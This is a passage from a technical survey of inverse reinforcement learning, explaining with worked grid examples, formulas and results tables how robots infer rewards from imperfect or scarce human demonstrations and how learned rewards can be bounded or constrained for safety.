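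Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proof, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People disagree about which choices are mistakes, so the account would also need information that isn't in the behaviour.

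Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy a robot follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible. If every reward function fits the demonstrator's behaviour, the robot cannot rule that one out.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann thought the problem might still be solvable. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and hoped that a few would be enough to solve the problem.

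In robotics, the demonstrator can usually do the task, so the observer can safely dismiss the idea that they always pick the worst plan. But assuming that they did well isn't enough, because the detour would be optimal if the person wanted nothing or if they valued each of its moves. To rule out these explanations, the observer has to assume something about how the person would act if they wanted something else.

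Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two ways of doing this. Both assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. One method also assumes that the person's planner is close to optimal. The other assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, and uses those tasks to learn how the person plans, much as the dry corridors reveal β.

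In one study, 12 simulated demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven cells contained rewards. One demonstrator was perfect, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these six. A neural network represented the demonstrator's planner.

Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The known-reward method used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to train the planner. The near-optimal method started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The table shows how much true reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

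| Demonstrator | Network, assumes perfection | Network, assumes noise | Learns planner from known rewards | Learns planner, assumes near-optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

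Learning the demonstrator's planner worked better on average than assuming one. Assuming a perfect planner did well when demonstrators were biased but not noisy, probably because they still eventually reached the best cell, and knowing that cell was enough to earn most of the reward.

Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network instead of an exact planner lost far more than learning the planner gained. That holds for the perfect demonstrator, where the exact planner scored about ten points more. But the exact planner failed badly with some of the noisy demonstrators, and its average was well below that of both learning methods. A robot's designer would need to be confident that the demonstrator makes few random slips before choosing the exact planner.

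A further test by Shah and colleagues closely matches Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When they skipped the initial training on a perfect planner, the robot earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward. Yet this version correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect demonstrator's actions on new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with the initial training. Accurately predicting a person's actions is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

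The observer can also ask people what they want. In Kollmitz's hallway experiment, the participants' ratings showed they wanted more space than their demonstrations suggested. However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### When the observer knows the bias

Knowing a demonstrator's bias can make their mistakes useful. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational people by changing parts of Bellman's equation. For example, changing the discount factor makes a person short-sighted, and changing the transition probabilities can make them optimistic. In each of 20 small random MDPs, the observer had to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had.

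When the robot had a correct model of the person, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could be more informative about the reward than perfect rationality, if the bias had the right strength and the demonstrations were long enough. This is because perfect planners with different rewards often do the same thing.

In a simulated driving task, the driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four reward functions. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if speed had little weight, but went off the road to overtake if it had enough. An observer who knew that the driver planned three steps ahead gave the true reward function a probability of about 50 per cent on average (using the geometric mean). For the driver who planned seven steps ahead,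 the probability was 25 per cent, the same as guessing, because the driver behaved the same way under every reward function.

When the observer wrongly assumed an ordinary noisy demonstrator, its inference was often worse than keeping the prior. A rough model of the bias helped a lot. In many cases the observer did better than with the noisy model even when it misjudged the strength of the bias or confused two forms of short-sightedness. However, Chan and colleagues caution that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model of the irrationality.

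All these demonstrators were simulated, so the experimenters knew their biases. The observer has to guess a real person's biases, and a wrong guess can be harmful. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. If the observer instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may conclude that they enjoy writing through the night. A machine meant to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

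### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data and the robot stays in the demonstrator's environment.

| Model the observer assumes | When the learned reward gives the right best policies | When it also ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the person fits the model exactly and uses every optimal action | Not guaranteed even then |
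| Boltzmann-rational | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only β is wrong |

The Boltzmann-rational model identifies the best policies correctly as long as the best actions in each state remain the person's most common choices. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The short-sighted person on the two-route grid doesn't meet this condition because their usual choice at S is a mistake.

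If the observer learns every weight, an error in β is harmless here because it changes only the scale of the learned reward. In the two-route example, the penalty for each step is fixed at 1, so the error affects only *w*, and the learned trade-off between water and extra steps is wrong. Engineers who fix one weight by hand therefore need a good estimate of β.

Skalse and Abate proved that, under any of the three models, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one. The demonstrator's own false beliefs can cause such an error, because the demonstrator plans with the dynamics they imagine while the observer interprets their choices using the real ones.

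These are worst cases, and a small error often does little harm. On the two-route grid, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 1 takes the detour whenever *w* is above about 1.39, so they choose the wrong route only if *w* is between 1.39 and 2. In their shorter paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate also note that the problem can disappear if the observer can rule out enough reward functions in advance. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best.

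The same caution applies to small errors in the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that neither of the two noisy models can guarantee that a small change in behaviour leads to a small change in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on people whose preferences are so faint that they act almost at random. Two such people behave almost identically even if their preferences are exactly opposite. Few people who demonstrate a task for a robot will have preferences this faint.

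### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

An algorithm can use information about how well people performed the task, instead of modelling how they go wrong. Ranked-demonstration methods take demonstrations ordered from worst to best and look for a reward function that agrees with that order.

Suppose nobody in the two-route example takes the 6-step detour. One person goes through the wet cell, and two others stay dry but double back, taking 8 and 10 steps. Someone ranks the 8-step trip first, the 10-step trip second and the wet trip last. The first comparison shows that extra steps lower the reward, and the second shows that the wet cell is worse than six extra steps. Any reward that fits this ranking makes the 6-step detour the best route, so the robot can do better than everyone it watched.

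The demonstrators no longer have to be reliable, but the person who ranks their demonstrations does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further limits. The theory behind these methods guarantees better performance, but not that they will recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal. The methods also can't be used when two demonstrators are equally good but have different strengths.

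Kim and colleagues instead ask for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the algorithm keeps those that satisfy all the limits. In the two-route example, suppose one person takes the short route and is at most 1 worse than the best, so *w* is at most 3. Another stays dry but takes 8 steps and is at most 2 worse, so *w* is at least 2. With *w* between 2 and 3, the 6-step detour is best or tied for best, although neither person took it.

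Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that moved the agent to another cell. Each of 20 demonstrators knew about only one portal and planned as if the others didn't exist. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so zero is ideal. With one demonstrator, the new method scored 0.389 and a maximum-entropy method scored 0.564. With all 20, the new method improved to 0.043, but the maximum-entropy method barely changed, at 0.550, because it fitted one reward to everyone's pooled behaviour.

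This is encouraging when people don't know all their options, provided that somebody knows each one. But the method relies on the limits being true. If *w* is really 2.5 and the observer believes that the person on the short route is at most 0.2 worse than the best, the algorithm will place *w* between 2 and 2.2, and the observer can't detect the error from the data. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, which makes the method usable but removes the guarantee.

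Inferring what a person wants while they are still learning requires a different approach, because their early trips are weaker evidence of their preferences than their later ones. Suppose someone takes the detour on 5 of their first 10 trips and on 8 of the next 10. With β = 1, all 20 trips give *w* = 2.62, while the last 10 give *w* = 3.39.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can recover under two models of a demonstrator who is still learning. The first assumes only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find good actions by assuming that the learner's most recent action in each state is the best one. But no algorithm is guaranteed to find out how much worse the other actions are, because a learner who settles on one action may never show how much they value the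 others.

The second model assumes that the learner chooses noisily, using an estimate of the values of actions that approaches the truth. For a single repeated choice, the observer can count how often the learner has taken each action so far and convert the proportions *p*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) into rewards:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\right) + \text{constant}$$

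Here |*A*| is the number of actions. If the learner improves fast enough and keeps trying every action, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero as the early mistakes become a smaller share of the data. In a task with many states, the same method recovers the value of each action, *Q*, in the states the learner visits often.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved these results but did not test them on people or robots. The second model requires the observer to know β. Both models assume that the learner ends up choosing well, so neither fits a driver who learns to brake too late and never corrects the habit.

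## What happens when there are few demonstrations?

Demonstrations can give a robot too little information in three ways. There may be too few runs to estimate how the person behaves. There may be no runs through places the robot will later have to cross. Or the robot's model may lack a feature the person cares about, or contain two features that always appear together. Recording more of the same runs helps only with the first problem.

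### Too few runs

Suppose a person in the two-route example takes the detour on all 10 recorded trips. With β = 1, the probability of this record is

$$P(\text{10 detours} \mid w) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-2)}}\right)^{10}$$

This is about 0.001 at *w* = 2, 0.615 at *w* = 5 and 0.997 at *w* = 10. As with a single detour, it keeps rising with *w*, so no finite value of *w* is the best estimate.

Bayesian IRL gives an answer, but that answer depends heavily on the prior. If the prior treats the whole numbers from 0 to 6 as equally likely values of *w*, the mean of *w* after ten detours is 5.3. If the range is 0 to 20, the mean is 12.6. In the earlier building with a 14-step dry route, staying dry is worthwhile only if *w* is above 10. A robot that watches the same ten trips and plans with the mean will therefore wade through the water under the first prior and stay dry under the second.

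Estimating *w* from more trips on the old grid would be slow, because a person with *w* = 5 takes the wet route only about once in 21 trips, and a person with *w* = 10 about once in 3,000. One trip in the new building would be far more useful, because people with *w* = 5 and *w* = 15 make opposite choices there more than 99 per cent of the time.

### Places nobody demonstrated

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies what a robot should do about terrain it has no information on. It uses a reward function that a designer wrote by hand, but the same reasoning works for demonstrations. In the paper's example, the designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward has no penalty for lava, and the robot drives straight through lava when it later encounters some.

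Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Let θ̃ be the weights Alice wrote and θ the weights she intends. Let φ̃ be the features that a robot following θ̃ accumulates on average on the training map. If Alice tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour on that map, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, \theta \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(\theta)}\, P(\theta)$$

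Here β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards, and *Z*(θ) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and *Z*(θ). If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing her reward doesn't change the robot's belief about the lava weight.

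One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations amounts to running maximum-entropy IRL on β imaginary demonstrations with features φ̃. A robot that learns from real demonstrations on a lava-free map faces the same inference problem.

Being uncertain is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing an unfamiliar cell could be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and crossing it saves three steps. The shortcut gains 3 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights θ<sub>i</sub> and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them:

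$$\max_{\tau}\, \min_{i}\; \theta_i \cdot f(\tau)$$

In the worst case, the shortcut earns 7 less reward than going round, so the robot goes round. A more cautious version of the method picks the worst weights separately at each step. This version was more reliable, probably because no single sample had to contain the worst value for every kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a feature everywhere doesn't change which plan has the best average reward, but it can change which plan has the best worst-case reward. Of the reference points tested, the average features from the training map worked best.

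The training grids were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test grids included 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

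This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even something valuable such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued this idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines batches of such questions with cautious planning.

### How much worse could the robot be?

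A robot with a distribution over rewards can estimate how badly its own policy might do. For a policy π and a possible reward function *R*, the policy loss is the gap between π and the best policy for *R*:

$$L(\pi, R) = V^{*}_{R} - V^{\pi}_{R}$$

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) sample reward functions with Bayesian IRL, calculate the robot's loss under each one and sort the losses. The 95 per cent value at risk is the loss that the robot exceeds under at most 5 per cent of the sampled reward functions.

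In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the most probable penalty after 8 detours in 10 trips was *w* = 3. In a building where staying dry takes four extra steps, a robot using this value goes through the water. That is worse than staying dry by 1 if *w* is really 5 (probability 11 per cent) and by 2 if *w* is 6 (probability 2 per cent). The value at risk is therefore 1 at the 95 per cent level and 2 at the 99 per cent level.

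Sampling adds error, so Brown and Niekum use a slightly larger loss from the sorted list. Out of 1,000 sampled losses, the 950th estimates the 95 per cent value at risk, and the 961st is an upper bound on it with 95 per cent confidence.

They tried this on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain and compared it with a bound that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2008.

| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
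|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The true loss was within Brown and Niekum's bound in 98 per cent of cases. No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, because the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. With nine demonstrations, the older bound is above 10, so it is uninformative. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94.

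But the older bound makes weaker assumptions, since it needs no prior and no value of β. Brown and Niekum's test suited their method, because they drew the true rewards from the prior and used perfect demonstrators. In another test, the demonstrators acted at random 20 per cent of the time. With β = 50, which overstates how reliable these demonstrators were, the bound was often below the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds.

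Brown and Niekum used the bound to rank three policies for driving on a simulated motorway, given a single demonstration of safe driving. One policy never hit another car and preferred the right-hand lane, one ignored other cars, and one hit them on purpose. Their bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively, which correctly ranked them from best to worst. A worst-case bound that compared only average features ranked the safe policy last, because the demonstrator had used all the lanes and the safe policy mostly used one.

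In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) turned this into a rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations. They divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. The robot stops asking for more demonstrations once the 95 per cent value at risk of this ratio falls below a chosen limit.

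With the limit set at 0.3, eleven people teaching a simulated robot had to demonstrate an action in 22 per cent of the states in a grid world and 25 per cent in a driving task. Two simpler stopping rules, one of which was to wait until three demonstrations in a row left the policy unchanged, required 45 to 69 per cent. The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule required over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations from these people than from simulated demonstrators who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people choose more informative examples.

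### Trading average reward against risk

Planning for the worst case can make a robot useless, like a car that never merges onto a busy road, while planning for the average ignores rare disasters. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the engineer choose a point in between. Their method, BROIL, looks at the total reward *X* that a policy would earn under each possible reward function, and maximises

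$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X]$$

CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of *X* over the worst 1 − α fraction of the possibilities. With λ = 1 the robot ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only those worst cases.

In the building where staying dry takes four extra steps, the dry route earns −8 for certain. After 8 detours in 10, the wet route earns −7.58 on average. In its worst 5 per cent of cases, it averages −9.4, because it earns −10 two-fifths of the time and −9 otherwise. The robot therefore takes the wet route if λ is above 0.77 and the dry route if λ is lower.

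Brown and colleagues chose CVaR because value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are and is NP-hard to optimise. CVaR can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

For the wet route, the best σ is −9, which gives −9 − 20 × 0.02 = −9.4 again. When the problem is written in this form, a linear programme can find the best policy, even with thousands of states.

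In one experiment, a single demonstration crossed only white cells and avoided the red ones. It showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much, and nothing about what to do in the top right corner of the grid. A robot that planned with the average reward took a shortcut from that corner through red cells. With λ = 0 and *X* defined as the robot's total reward, it still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also have low rewards and the way round was long. When *X* was instead its reward minus the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely.

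Setting λ to zero may therefore not produce behaviour that most people would call cautious. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

### Asking for the right demonstration

Someone who puts a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the middle, may not mind where on the table it goes, or may want it above a cup. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses this example to argue that a robot should choose what to ask next. The robot calculates the value at risk of its policy loss from each possible starting state, asks for a demonstration from the state where this is highest, and updates its beliefs. It repeats this until the highest value falls below a limit.

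For the vase, the robot generated 50 rearrangements of the table and asked about the one where its placement might be furthest from the person's. This led to smaller errors than asking about random arrangements. A simulated person gave the answers in this test, but Brown and colleagues then checked the learned weights on a real robot. In a grid world, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as questions chosen this way to bring the worst loss below 0.01. When Trinh and colleagues added this way of asking to their stopping rule, people had to demonstrate only about 13 per cent fewer states.

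Other rules for choosing which demonstrations to request can fail badly. One rule selects demonstrations through states where the person's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested it in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on a grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the person's choice there is always unpredictable. The rule therefore kept selecting the jail forever, although demonstrations there provided no useful information.

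Their own method asks about the robot's possible mistakes. Let *E* record, for every state and alternative action, whether the robot's planned action is at least as good, slightly worse or much worse. The robot asks for a demonstration τ from the starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> that it expects to reveal the most about *E*, given the demonstrations *D* so far:

$$\max_{s_0}\; I(\tau;\, E \mid s_0, D)$$

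*I* is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing τ reduces the uncertainty about *E*. The aim is a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Bajgar and colleagues proved that until the robot has such a policy, some question always provides at least this much information:

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|A|^2\,(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}$$

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must eventually succeed. This was the first such guarantee for choosing demonstrations from people who make mistakes.

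The guarantee is very loose. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it allows more than a trillion questions. In experiments on grids of this size, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the target within 50 questions. On smaller grids where the robot could start anywhere, the 2019 rule did about as well. The method has so far been tested only with finitely many states, and it assumes that the robot knows β.

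### Learning from failed runs

Good demonstrations may be scarce when bad ones are easy to produce, especially in a simulator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* extends maximum causal entropy IRL with a second set of weights for runs that someone has labelled as failures:

$$R(s,a) = (\theta^{D} + \theta^{F}) \cdot \phi(s,a), \qquad \theta^{F} = \frac{\mu_F(\pi) - \tilde\mu_F}{\lambda}$$

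The weights θ<sup>D</sup> change step by step, as usual, until the robot's features match those of the successful runs. The weights θ<sup>F</sup> push the robot's features μ<sub>F</sub>(π) away from the average features μ̃<sub>F</sub> of the failed runs. λ controls how much the failures count. They have little influence at first, when λ is large, and more as it shrinks.

Suppose the robot in the two-route example takes each route half the time, averaging 5 steps and 0.5 wet cells. A failed run took the short route, with 4 steps and 1 wet cell. With λ = 1, θ<sup>F</sup> is +1 per step and −0.5 per wet cell. The penalty for wet cells makes sense, but the reward for extra steps does not. The label "failed" does not identify which feature caused the failure, so the successful runs have to correct the error through θ<sup>D</sup>.

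In a simulated world with a target and a moving obstacle, adding failed runs to the successful ones helped even when the two were similar in some ways. It still helped when the successful runs came from 2,000 starting states and the failed ones from only five.

The researchers also recorded 47 runs in which an expert steered a telepresence robot around a person, and created 59 failed runs in a simulator by bumping into people, following them or standing too close. The new method again did better than ordinary IRL. However, nobody knew the expert's true reward, so the researchers treated the rewards that IRL had inferred from these runs as the true ones. They did not run the learned policy on the robot.

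### Missing features and features that appear together

A robot that cannot express the right reward can become confident in a wrong one. Suppose it counts steps but has no sensor for water. The person takes the detour on 8 trips out of 10, which steps alone can explain only if the person enjoys walking. With β = 1, the best fit is a reward of +0.69 for each step. After thousands of trips in the same proportion, the robot is almost certain of this value, and its estimated policy loss is close to zero. It therefore takes the longer route even in a building where both routes are dry.

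None of the bounds above protects against this, because they cover only rewards that the robot's features can express. Trinh and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method needs a prior that includes a reward close to the true one.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives an example with a robot arm. A woman pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The arm has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes its distance from the table, so it learns to move closer to the table.

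A possible warning sign is that no available reward explains the person's behaviour well. If the robot without a water sensor can only consider penalties for steps, every candidate predicts the detour on less than half of trips, but the person took it on 8 out of 10. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that robots measure this fit and learn less from a person's input when it is poor. The paper demonstrates the idea on a robot arm with seven joints. Measuring fit would not help the robot that can conclude that people enjoy walking, because that explanation fits perfectly.

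When two features always appear together, the robot cannot separate their effects, even if it has the right features. If the wet cell is also the only dark one, the robot can infer from 8 detours in 10 trips that water and darkness together have a penalty of 3.39. It cannot learn how much of that penalty comes from darkness, however many trips it observes on this grid. In a building where the short route is dark but dry, a detour of two extra steps is worthwhile only if darkness accounts for more than 2 of the 3.39.

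Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar case with two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that optimized the written reward exactly as given could head for the lava. Their method treated both sensors as equally plausible guides to what Alice wanted, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

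When a method settles on one reward, it may be hard to tell that the reward is wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards learned from people's preferences between behaviours looked close to the true reward on the training data but led to bad behaviour once a policy optimised them. Irrelevant features made this more likely, and removing them fixed some cases.

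Cloned policies have the same weakness. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that pulls books from a shelf, either sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion was more common against a particular background colour. After the researchers removed the demonstrations that caused failures, mostly sideways pulls in front of a white background, the retrained robot succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts.

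Recent work uses language to supply information missing from the demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses the person's instruction to identify which parts of the state matter. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when only the other parts change. If the instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next, on the theory that people keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. The robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward better than asking random questions or simply collecting more data. Wide variation can also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, which a further demonstration may reveal. But the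 robot can check only the features it measures, so the robot without a water sensor would never ask about water.

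## How can a learned reward keep a robot's policy safe?

A learned reward lets the robot trade safety for speed. With *w* = 3.39, for example, the robot crosses the wet cell if staying dry takes four extra steps. Engineers can give the learned reward more weight, but a hard limit requires a separate mechanism, such as a cap on cost or a filter that checks each action.

### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

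Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, combined a reward inferred from demonstrations with an existing one. They used the video game Pac-Man, in which a player clears a maze of dots while ghosts chase the player. Two capsules in the maze make the ghosts edible for a short time, and eating a ghost earns 200 points. The researchers wanted a player that doesn't eat ghosts, but they conveyed this rule only through examples.

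The researchers generated the demonstrations with a program. They trained a policy on the game's points, minus 1,000 for each ghost eaten, and made 3 per cent of its actions random to imitate human error. They recorded 100 demonstrations and inferred a reward from them with Abbeel and Ng's method. As a check, they also inferred a reward from 100 demonstrations of ordinary high-scoring play.

| Event | Points in the game | Weight from ordinary play | Weight from play that spares ghosts |
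|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +0.002 | +0.003 |
| Winning | +500 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.95 | −0.23 |

A ghost is worth 20 dots in the game but about 116 dots under the weights learned from ordinary play. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the game's reward and the learned one still lead to nearly the same best policy. The weights in the last column clearly reflect the rule, since they make eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing.

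A policy trained only on the reward in the last column averaged 1,268.52 points over 100 games and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or about three in total. A policy trained on the game's own points averaged 1,675.86. A player can score at most 1,370 points without eating ghosts and 2,170 with them, so the first policy came close to the limit for a player that eats no ghosts.

### Switching between two policies

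Demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid without being good at the task itself. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore kept both policies and added an orchestrator, which decides at every step which of them controls Pac-Man. The orchestrator's only information about the game is the distance to the nearest edible ghost. From this it estimates how well each policy would do, and it improves its estimates by trying both. It learns from a combined reward:

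$$\lambda\,\big[r_C + \gamma V_C(s')\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\big[r_R + \gamma V_R(s')\big]$$

Here *r*<sub>C</sub> is the reward inferred from the demonstrations and *r*<sub>R</sub> is the game's points. *V*<sub>C</sub> and *V*<sub>R</sub> are the values of the next state under the cautious and score-maximising policies. The orchestrator always uses the score-maximising policy when λ = 0 and the cautious one when λ = 1.

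As λ rose, the number of ghosts the player ate dropped abruptly, from many at every tested value up to 0.215 to almost none above 0.22.

A rough calculation explains the jump. The researchers rescaled the learned weights to about the size of the game's points, which makes eating a ghost worth about −930. Counting only immediate rewards, a ghost is worth eating if 200(1 − λ) is more than 930λ, which holds when λ is below about 0.18. Every chance to eat a ghost involves nearly the same comparison, so all the decisions flip at about the same λ. The observed threshold is slightly higher, probably because the orchestrator also counts later rewards.

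At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the score-maximising policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to the cautious policy while the ghosts were edible, and then switch back. Caution is unnecessary the rest of the time because the player can break the rule only when a ghost is edible.

An engineer could merge the data instead of the policies, by adding demonstrations of high-scoring play to the cautious ones and inferring a single reward from all of them. Another option is to train one policy on a weighted sum of the rewards.

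In the two-route example, suppose the cautious person takes the detour on 8 of 10 trips, and a robot that minimizes only the number of steps takes the short route on all 10 of its trips. The pooled data contain 8 detours in 20 trips, from which maximum-entropy IRL infers *w* = 1.59, so the resulting robot walks through the water. Merging the rewards instead gives *w* = 3.39λ, and the robot avoids the water only if λ is above 0.59. An orchestrator that switches between policies involves the same trade-off at S, but it logs which policy was in control at each step. Noothigattu and colleagues chose to merge policies because of this transparency, and they tested only that option.

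None of the three options guarantees a limit on how many ghosts the player eats. Even with λ = 1, the player eats one occasionally. The designer can't predict the number from λ, so has to find the threshold by experiment, and the threshold moves when the game changes. By the same rough calculation, a player with λ = 0.4 would start eating ghosts again if the bonus for each rose from 200 to more than about 620 points.

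### A ceiling on a learned cost

A constrained MDP removes this dependence on the size of the payoff by setting a ceiling on cost. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents the first method for recovering such cumulative constraints from demonstrations.

In the two-route example, the person stepped in the wet cell on 2 of 10 trips, so an engineer might set a limit of 0.2 wet cells per trip. In the building where staying dry takes four extra steps, a robot with this limit takes the wet route on at most one trip in five, even if the reward for arriving early is increased.

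The ceiling limits only the average, so it would also allow a robot to enter wet cells 20 times on one trip in a hundred and never on the others. The paper suggests that a limit that holds with a chosen probability may be more useful, but leaves this to future work. It also warns that many combinations of reward and cost can explain the same demonstrations. For example, someone who rarely enters wet cells may dislike water, or may be close to a limit on how often they are allowed in.

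The term "soft constraint" can be misleading because it may also mean a penalty. In an example grid from *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), certain actions, cells and features carry different penalties, but none are banned. If such penalties are simply added to the reward, the robot can still accept them when it gains enough reward elsewhere. Inferring bans from demonstrations is a separate problem.

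### Checking each policy before using it

If engineers can state the safety requirement themselves, a computer can test whether a learned policy meets it. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) uses a model checker for this, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a policy and an MDP. The requirement is a maximum probability *p*\* of entering an unsafe state within a certain number of steps.

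They illustrated the need for this on an 8-by-8 grid where every move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The expert's policy had a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but the 10,000 demonstrations included only trips that reached the goal without entering one. Abbeel and Ng's method learned from them that the goal is good, but not how to tell unsafe cells from other unremarkable ones. The resulting policy had an 82.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell.

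Zhou and Li put the model checker inside the learning loop:

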